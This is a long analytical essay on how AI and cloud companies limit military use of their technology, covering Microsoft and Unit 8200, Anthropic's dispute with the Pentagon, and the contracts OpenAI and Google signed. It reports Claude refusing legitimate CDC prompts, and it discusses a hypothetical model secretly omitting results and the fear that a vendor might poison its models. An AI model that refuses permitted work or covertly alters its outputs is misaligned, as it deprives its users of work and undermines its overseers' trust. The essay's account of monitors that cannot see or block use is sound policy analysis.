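In May 2025, after employees and news reports raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of its first review. It had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, and had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used the company's technology to harm people. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

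The Guardian published its investigation on 6 August. Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity. The military denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. That evidence is hard to reconcile with the military's denial. Smith also explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and that nobody had looked at the ministry's files.

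Microsoft has a good reason not to read customers' files. A hospital or a bank would be reluctant to use a cloud company that opened customers' data whenever a newspaper made an allegation. But this policy explains only part of the delay, since the second review didn't read the files either and still found enough to act on in business records, many of which Microsoft presumably already had in May.

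By May, the people who understood those records had apparently not explained them to headquarters. An intelligence source told the journalists that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio, so "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* concludes that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people disclosed the least.

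The journalists had the leaked documents and 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Smith thanked the Guardian, noting that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not access. Business records can show that an intelligence agency is storing a lot of data and paying for AI, but someone with inside knowledge has to disclose that the data is a population's phone calls.

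Employees also applied pressure in public. The group No Azure for Apartheid disrupted Nadella's speech at the company's May conference, and protesters occupied Smith's office in August. Microsoft fired four employees over on-site protests, according to All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit’s cloud access*. The protests' contribution to the cutoff is hard to judge, because the Guardian's evidence and the legal risk in Europe also pushed the company toward it.

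### The terms and the services

Smith said that Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. An early 2025 version of the acceptable use policy, in Microsoft's *For Online Services*, forbids customers to break the law or "to violate the rights of others" but does not mention surveillance. Microsoft's separate code of conduct for AI services bans unlawful surveillance, persistent tracking of a person without valid consent, and judging someone's risk of criminality solely from a profile.

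The code covers only AI services, so for the stored calls Microsoft probably had to rely on the general wording about rights. That wording let the company act without proving that the unit had broken a particular law, but it is vague enough that a customer could struggle to know in advance what it forbids. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, according to the company's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026.

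Smith did not name the subscriptions that Microsoft disabled. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reported that the unit had lost large-scale data processing, including AI tools for analysis. Cybersecurity work continued, and according to the June 2026 summary, Microsoft still provides the ministry with software and with professional, cloud and AI services, including translation. An army can use translation for equipment manuals, but also to make intercepted Arabic calls usable by commanders who read only Hebrew. Without a list of the disabled services, outsiders cannot tell whether another unit could do similar work with what remains.

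Critics thought the cutoff was too narrow. SC Media reported that Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft employee, called it "a significant and unprecedented win" but wanted much more. Amnesty International welcomed the decision and asked the company to review all its contracts with Israel.

### Where the calls went

By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had probably moved most of the recordings. ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft disables cloud services for Israeli intel unit citing surveillance misuse* reports that the unit began moving them to Amazon Web Services within days of the August article, about seven weeks before the cutoff. Neither Amazon nor the military would comment, according to JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*. Moving most of them in seven weeks is plausible, since a single 100-gigabit connection running at full capacity could carry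 8,000 terabytes in about a week.

The military said it had expected the cutoff, backed up the data and suffered no damage to its operations. It had an obvious interest in saying so. A backup also preserves only the recordings, not the system that analyses them. Israel Hayom noted that Azure had also provided real-time processing and large-scale analysis of communications, and that moving to another provider would take time. Some analysis may therefore have slowed, but no public evidence shows that it stopped.

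Microsoft could switch off services to Unit 8200 because they ran in its own data centres. Anthropic says it has no such power over Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. An article from the Israel Democracy Institute described Microsoft's decision as a button in Redmond that "dimmed the lights in a Tel Aviv data room", and used it to warn against relying on foreign clouds. That description probably exaggerates the effect on the unit, which had weeks to prepare because the publicity that led Microsoft to refuse also alerted the unit to the need to move.

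A sudden cutoff would have been more disruptive, but it could also have deprived the army of intelligence about real attacks. Berger argues that a company storing a security agency's data must be extraordinarily cautious before cutting off access. Microsoft also promises in its acceptable use policy to give reasonable notice before a suspension, unless it thinks it must act at once.

The move may also make another refusal less likely. In 2021 Israel chose Amazon and Google for Nimbus, its main government cloud contract, and both companies promised data centres in Israel, which reduces exposure to foreign regulators. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that people in the industry believe the two companies also accepted terms that let the government collect data more freely and make it harder for the companies to cancel. It is unclear whether the recordings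 fall under those terms, but if they do, Microsoft's refusal moved the work to a supplier that is less free to refuse it.

### Departures and new rules in 2026

The inquiry then spread to other military units. Globes reported in May 2026 that a team from headquarters had questioned Alon Haimovich, head of Microsoft Israel, about a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the defence ministry used the company's systems. Haimovich left at the end of that month. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praised his results and did not mention an investigation. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli office.

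EFF and four other groups asked Microsoft on 7 May to publish its findings. The summary Microsoft released in June is a few pages long and repeats the September findings. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* notes that the summary omits the staff departures.

Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of sensitive work, and more guidance for staff. Employees can now report concerns anonymously through an internal portal. The company is also reviewing how it handles security clearances in some countries, which could matter a lot if employees with clearances know what a customer is doing but think they aren't allowed to tell headquarters. These measures are sensible, but none lets Microsoft see what a customer stores, so it will still depend on someone to report misuse.

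It is unclear how much Israeli military work Microsoft still has. The Jerusalem Post reported after the cutoff that the army still relied largely on Microsoft's servers. By May 2026, according to Globes, defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft with mostly simple products such as desktop software. The defence ministry's contract comes up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale.

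On 7 December, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning about its contracts, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). *Sızdırılan belgeler Microsoft'un İsrail'in gözetleme altyapısındaki rolünü ortaya çıkardı*, a Turkish news report from Yakın Doğu Haber, describes a complaint to the Dutch data protection authority alleging that Microsoft's Dutch data centre helps run an app the Israeli army uses to monitor Palestinians in the West Bank.

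### The unit's own language model

Berger warns that if companies cut off security agencies more often, the agencies may stop relying on them. Unit 8200 had begun building its own language model well before Microsoft acted, partly because another company had turned the unit down. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (March 2025) draws on three Israeli security sources and a public lecture by Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader.

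After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the military set up a team to adapt the technology. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it install the model on an internal, offline system. The team made little progress at first, partly because of this refusal and partly because existing models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects Palestinians use on the phone.

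The unit had plenty of spoken Arabic. One source said the unit trained its model on about 100 billion words, some of them from intercepted conversations. That is more than two and a half times the text in the hypothetical agency's million files. A security source described even calls with no intelligence value as "gold" for training, giving the example of somebody telling a friend to come outside because he was waiting by the school. A rule that applied only when an analyst searched for a person would not cover using calls to train a model.

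The project still needed skills from private companies. It advanced after October 2023, when the army called up reservists who worked on language models at technology firms. The co-head of AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company, confirmed that some of his employees had contributed during their reserve duty. Google said that its employees' reserve service was not connected to the company. Even if an AI company refuses to supply its model to an army, it can't easily stop its employees from using their expertise there.

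The army also got around OpenAI's refusal by later buying access to the company's models through Microsoft Azure. This did not give the unit the model it had wanted on its own offline system, but it shows that a refusal may achieve little when a reseller offers the same technology on other terms.

The new model was still in training in late 2024, and it is unclear whether the unit has used it in operations. Smaller models were already transcribing calls, translating them into Hebrew and picking out people whose words suggested "troublemaking". Sources said these tools had increased arrests, partly because commanders could choose suspects without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's linguists. One source said that sometimes a division commander simply "wants 100 arrests per month in his area".

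If the large model works, no outside company can ban the unit's account, filter its requests or end its service, and the unit can train the model not to refuse. Few agencies have as many recordings or can call up staff from AI companies. But an agency starting now could download an open-weight model and train it further on the calls it has already recorded, instead of building a model from nothing.

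## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Unit 8200 responded to Microsoft's refusal by moving its recordings to another company. The Pentagon also had other suppliers when Anthropic rejected its contract terms in February 2026, but it went further and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a firm from defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts under two laws, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September.

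### The contract and its two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that Anthropic supplied through partner companies. That July the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It seems to have trusted the company then, since its counterintelligence agency had cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public record of the dispute and treats nearly all of this history as undisputed.

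Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its rules for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means using weapons that choose and attack targets with no person in control.

The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either of these written limits and could not directly see how the department used its models. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. Anthropic could not read the scores, and the monitor could not block anything.

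Government users had run into Anthropic's limits before. Law enforcement agencies had complained that the company's usage policy stifled them, and in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result. The government's lawyers later cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company. It is better evidence that refusals meant for other users can obstruct a public health agency and that the agency will notice them.

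### What Anthropic refused

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy. In a memorandum section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause in every contract for AI services.

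Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It therefore refused a contract term rather than a particular job. The judgment does not describe any surveillance task that the department requested or that Claude Gov declined. Between December and early March, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if they could not agree.

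According to more specific press accounts, Anthropic would have let the NSA analyse data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but not Americans' commercial data. The August judgment does not confirm this distinction, because it mentions neither the act nor purchased data. The judgment is consistent with the distinction, however, because the Pentagon's version of the usage policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence.

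Lawfare has published criticism that the red lines are badly drawn, and the one on surveillance is vague. The court's account defines neither "mass" nor "surveillance". The department could describe the warehouse search, with its four hundred phones, as a lead in a smuggling case. It could say that reading records it had already bought was analysis, not surveillance. The limit covers only Americans, so a foreign student in Ohio would get no protection. The drafts that Amodei and Michael exchanged may have been more precise, because on 15 January Amodei sent a detailed explanation of the proposed limits.

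Contracts often contain vague terms, and the parties can usually argue about what they mean. In this case, only the department would have known enough about a use that might have broken the terms to raise the question.

### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

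The judge later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation in a post, adding that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

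Michael wrote a four-page memorandum afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) explains that the department relied on section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and a provision of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Later that week, the department's chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

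Michael was still negotiating. On 4 March, the day after the determination, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Civilian agencies moved faster than the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's tools. The Treasury stopped using Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block access to Anthropic's tools. An Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that it could lose at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

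The government later retreated from the broadest part of Hegseth's order. The Justice Department told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The government eventually conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commerce with Anthropic.

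### Whether the law already forbids it

One of the two reasons Amodei gave the department for the limit on surveillance was that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", in ways that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, so a ban in a contract is unnecessary.

The Pentagon's reply is right about some kinds of surveillance. For example, the Pentagon could not lawfully record every phone call in Ohio. But agencies consider it lawful to buy and analyse Americans' location records, so an any-lawful-use clause would permit them to use a model to score a million people from a purchased file. Most people would probably call that mass surveillance.

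Michael's memorandum also undercuts the claim that the limits only repeated the law. He complained that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". He may have been thinking mainly of weapons, since he did not discuss the two limits separately. Still, if the surveillance limit had added nothing to the law, the department would have given up very little by accepting it.

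Anthropic's other reason was that Claude was not reliable enough. The company warned that using the model for domestic surveillance could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". This could easily happen if the model ran its own searches on each of a suspect's contacts.

The reliability argument is the weaker of the two for this particular limit, though. Anthropic let the department use the same models on foreign intelligence, where they would make the same kinds of mistakes, and a foreigner wrongly flagged as an arms smuggler may suffer more than an American would. The argument also weakens as models improve. A perfectly accurate model would make bulk analysis of Americans more intrusive, and the gap in the law would remain.

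### Whether a supplier may set limits

The Pentagon's broader objection is that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026) argues the same for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects that the military cannot be sure it can depend on an essential product if the supplier keeps control over its lawful uses.

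Two episodes gave the department some grounds for this worry. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

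The second episode matters little. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to how the department had used Claude in the operation, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. Asking a question is very different from shutting off Claude, which Anthropic could not have done anyway.

The offer of exceptions is more awkward for Anthropic. With a fixed limit, a commander knows in advance what the software can't be used for and can plan to use something else. If an exception requires a phone call, a company executive takes part in the decision without the classified facts or a public mandate. The department had good reason to dislike that arrangement, although it could have avoided it by not asking for exceptions.

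A limit is easier to defend when the company states it openly before the sale. A supplier that the customer can replace controls its own product but cannot veto the customer's operations. The Pentagon's objection would be much stronger if only one company made an adequate model, or if a company imposed a new limit after the military had come to depend on its model. Neither describes this case. Hegseth himself said that the department had many other vendors, and the department had worked under both restrictions for as long as it had used Claude Gov.

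Anthropic was entitled to set its terms, and the department was entitled to reject them and buy elsewhere. Those rights do not make company terms a good way to govern surveillance. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions in a few months of private negotiation, and nobody outside had a say in which ones it kept.

### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the directives and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. She set the designation aside on 27 August.

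Her findings on the technology were the most damaging to the government. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change anything, the company has to train a new model, which the department and outside cloud providers test before the department approves it.

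The government then changed its account of the danger. On 17 March Michael told the court it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future versions. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a new model, and said that access to deployed models had never been its real concern.

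Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a company's open arguments about contract terms. She saw no reason to think that Anthropic would turn to sabotage after months of polite negotiation.

She also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, which violated its right to due process. The officials had also broken their own rules. Nothing in the record showed that they had considered milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was conducting the negotiations, although the regulations assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence.

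At one hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop a company criticising the president. The government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the department was free to choose another AI supplier. Her judgment protects a company from punishment for speaking out, but it does not require the Pentagon to accept any limit on surveillance. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

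### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judgment left the other designation in place. In early September Michael posted that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under the 2018 act, and it had already shown some sympathy for the government.

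In April that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted.

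On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252 but considered the 2018 act broader. The table compares the two decisions.

| | California court, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Covert sabotage or subversion | Also "manipulating" a product so as to deny its function |
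| Is a bad motive needed? | In effect, yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the late notice lawful? | No | Yes; any error was harmless |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic answered that it had no back door or kill switch, and the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The department could keep the version it had already tested, but it could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

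The majority's last point is its strongest. A military that can never accept an update will soon have an outdated model, and every update reflects choices that Anthropic made in training. Testing helps but cannot cover every situation in which a model might behave differently.

But the same reasoning applies to every company that makes language models, because they all shape behaviour through training. In California the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from the others in refusing to sign, and Bot Mutiny quotes the majority describing the exclusion as a response to the company's rejection of a term the department "deemed essential". The government's lawyers had argued differently before Lin, saying that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of the department's contractual rights, a risk that signing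 would not have reduced. Lin took their argument as an admission that signing would not have saved the company.

Henderson based her dissent on the words listed alongside "manipulate" in the statute. Because they include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she thought Congress meant deliberate deception. She concluded that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

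Her reading makes better sense of refusals, because the majority's definition could cover both open refusals and secret omissions. An analyst whose model openly declines to rank a million Americans by suspicion knows at once and can use another tool. But if a model secretly left some smugglers off the list, nobody might find out until the missile parts had arrived.

### The request for a rehearing

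On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling. The company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) agrees with the company about the statute and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower set of threats.

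Other technology companies have a stake in the case. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might count as a supply chain risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges.

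The petition for rehearing has a fair chance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, and expects it to rehear this one, though three cases are a small sample. The court had not announced a decision by mid-November, and the September ruling stands until it does.

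### A promise the company cannot check

Even if the Pentagon had signed a contract with both limits, an analyst could still have loaded a purchased file of a million Americans' movements into Claude Gov and asked for the five hundred most suspicious people, and Anthropic would not have known.

The contract would matter only if somebody inside objected. A department lawyer might read the clause before approving the project, or a contractor's engineer might refuse to build it. Someone might also tell a journalist, as 11 sources did about Unit 8200's recordings, though a person who leaks a classified American programme risks prison. If the project became known, the clause would give Anthropic grounds to complain or withdraw, and would make it harder for officials to claim that nobody had told them the work was prohibited.

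The department seems not to have considered the limits meaningless, since it spent months trying to remove them when it could have signed and quietly ignored them. Perhaps it expected its lawyers and contractors to obey the terms. It may equally have objected in principle to a company setting limits, or cared mostly about weapons. The public record does not show which.

A trained refusal would work without monitoring, but it is the kind of control that worried the D.C. Circuit's majority. If Anthropic trained Claude Gov to decline bulk analysis of Americans, the department would probably discover this in testing and could reject that version. Under the September ruling, it might also cite the training as a reason to exclude the company. Training the limit into the model would work better than writing it into the contract, because Anthropic can't detect a breach of the contract, but it would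 expose the company to a heavier penalty.

How much that penalty deters other companies depends on how much money they can afford to lose. Anthropic could afford a long fight. The government argued in court that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since the designation, although Lin replied that her order had shielded the company from most of the harm. A smaller company that depended on defence work might have accepted the Pentagon's terms immediately.

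Anthropic also kept some bargaining power because officials still wanted its products. In April, while the 2018 act designation was in force, Amodei held talks at the White House about Mythos, a new model that Anthropic had first offered for defensive cybersecurity. The talks are described in the court record as "productive and constructive". According to news reports cited in the judgment, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos that month. The reports do not specify whether the agency uses it to read anyone's messages, or what terms govern its use.

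OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in February, so the department did not have to wait for an alternative supplier for the work Anthropic had refused.

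## The AI companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon had a possible replacement for Claude before Anthropic's deadline passed. On 23 February 2026 a defence official confirmed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was resisting. OpenAI followed on 27 February and Google in the spring, and by 1 May the department had agreements with eight companies.

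Only OpenAI has published much of its agreement with the Pentagon, so that agreement is the best test of whether a company can accept an any-lawful-use clause and still prohibit bulk analysis of Americans' data.

### What OpenAI agreed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the company's deal with the Pentagon hours after publicly backing Anthropic's stand, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out three red lines, which barred the Pentagon from using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

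The contract wording the company published was weaker than the red lines. The wording let the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". It required intelligence work involving private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other existing rules, and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. The department could fairly easily have justified using a purchased file of a million people's movements under these terms, by arguing that information on sale from a broker isn't private or that restricted access made its monitoring constrained.

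OpenAI's staff denied this. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, saying that the agreement did not permit analysis of bulk data bought from brokers. Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had "no legal authority" for such work. She was wrong about the government's view of the law, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress in 2021 that it bought and searched phone location data. Senator Ron Wyden said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) that the Pentagon had bought and analysed such data for years.

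Altman then asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract. OpenAI published two new clauses on 2 March. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported that nobody had formally signed them yet, and quoted Altman admitting that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". According to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance.

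### Reading the clause

The first new clause bars "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. In the second, the department "understands" this limit to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

Suppose a Pentagon analyst loads a purchased location file on a million people in Ohio and asks the model for the five hundred most suspicious. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubts that the clause would stop the analyst. He told The Intercept that the Pentagon might not regard building dossiers on citizens from federal and commercial databases as "surveillance" at all. The published text does not define the word, so the Pentagon could argue this. But the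 clause covers the "use" of bought information as well as its procurement, and Carson's reading would give the word "use" almost no effect. A court would probably find the Ohio search a breach, if the case ever reached one.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" cause more trouble when a search for somebody else turns up Americans. The analyst running the warehouse search is looking for smugglers and could call Joan Pruitt's phone an incidental result. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called the qualifier "the get out of jail free card". Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense* also raises the question of how it affects incidental collection in large datasets. Some qualifier is reasonable, because a model working on foreign intelligence can't avoid all data about Americans. The contract could have addressed this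 by limiting what analysts do with that data once they find it, as the minimization rules for Section 702 do.

The first clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which is also ambiguous. It may mean only that the ban fits existing law, or it may mean that the ban goes no further than the law does, in which case the ban adds very little. EFF points out that the government has not taken legal compliance to rule out domestic surveillance. The mention of purchased data favours the first reading, since agencies already consider such purchases lawful and a ban limited to unlawful purchases would have little reason to mention them.

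The clause leaves out some people in the United States, such as a foreign student in Ohio, although OpenAI's general principles for national security work cover everyone within a government's jurisdiction. The clause also doesn't mention public posts, so it would apply to a project that scored people by what they wrote online only if the project itself counted as "monitoring".

OpenAI also says that the contract refers to surveillance laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change could not loosen the limits. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that contract law does not usually work this way. The published text gives some support to this objection, because it dates the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons to 25 January 2023 but refers to the intelligence directives only as "applicable". The full contract might settle the point, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has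 released it.

### Who would notice a breach

OpenAI's better argument is technical. The company says it supplies the model only through the cloud, runs its own safeguards, and can update the classifiers that filter requests and answers. Engineers with security clearances help the department use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI might notice a million similar requests about people in Ohio, which Anthropic could not have done with Claude Gov. OpenAI could then block the requests or end the contract.

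Documents obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit confirm part of this. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an amendment dated 27 February under which OpenAI places engineers inside military units, including combatant commands. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so the published material doesn't establish who reads the classifiers' warnings, or whether warnings about classified projects may be sent outside the building. Engineers whose job is to make the system useful to commanders may also be reluctant to inspect how it is used.

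The contract's two promises could also conflict. If OpenAI's filter blocks an analysis that the Pentagon's lawyers consider lawful, the company can cite its control of the safeguards, and the department can cite the clause allowing "all lawful purposes". The Intercept, citing CNBC, reported that Altman told employees that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the department used the contract. OpenAI could terminate the contract, but it would be relying on contested wording, and after the D.C. Circuit's September ruling against Anthropic, it might also risk an exclusion order of its own.

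The department evidently saw refusals as a problem. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, revealed a contract document that called for a version of OpenAI's model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected this language. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI's account may well be right, but the document would still show what the Pentagon asked for. The request isn't necessarily sinister, since military analysts handle a lot of violent material.

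Altman also announced that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement. That would also exclude the Defense Intelligence Agency, which buys location data. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract contained this provision. Jack Poulson found that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command at the time. This does not contradict Altman, because Cyber Command is a military command and not an intelligence agency, but it has shared a leader with the NSA and the two are not sharply separated.

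### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Google's agreement has softer wording and weaker controls. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* reports that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", but "should not" use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control". The final phrase seems to apply to both uses, in which case the department could conduct domestic mass surveillance as long as somebody supervised it. Google must also adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

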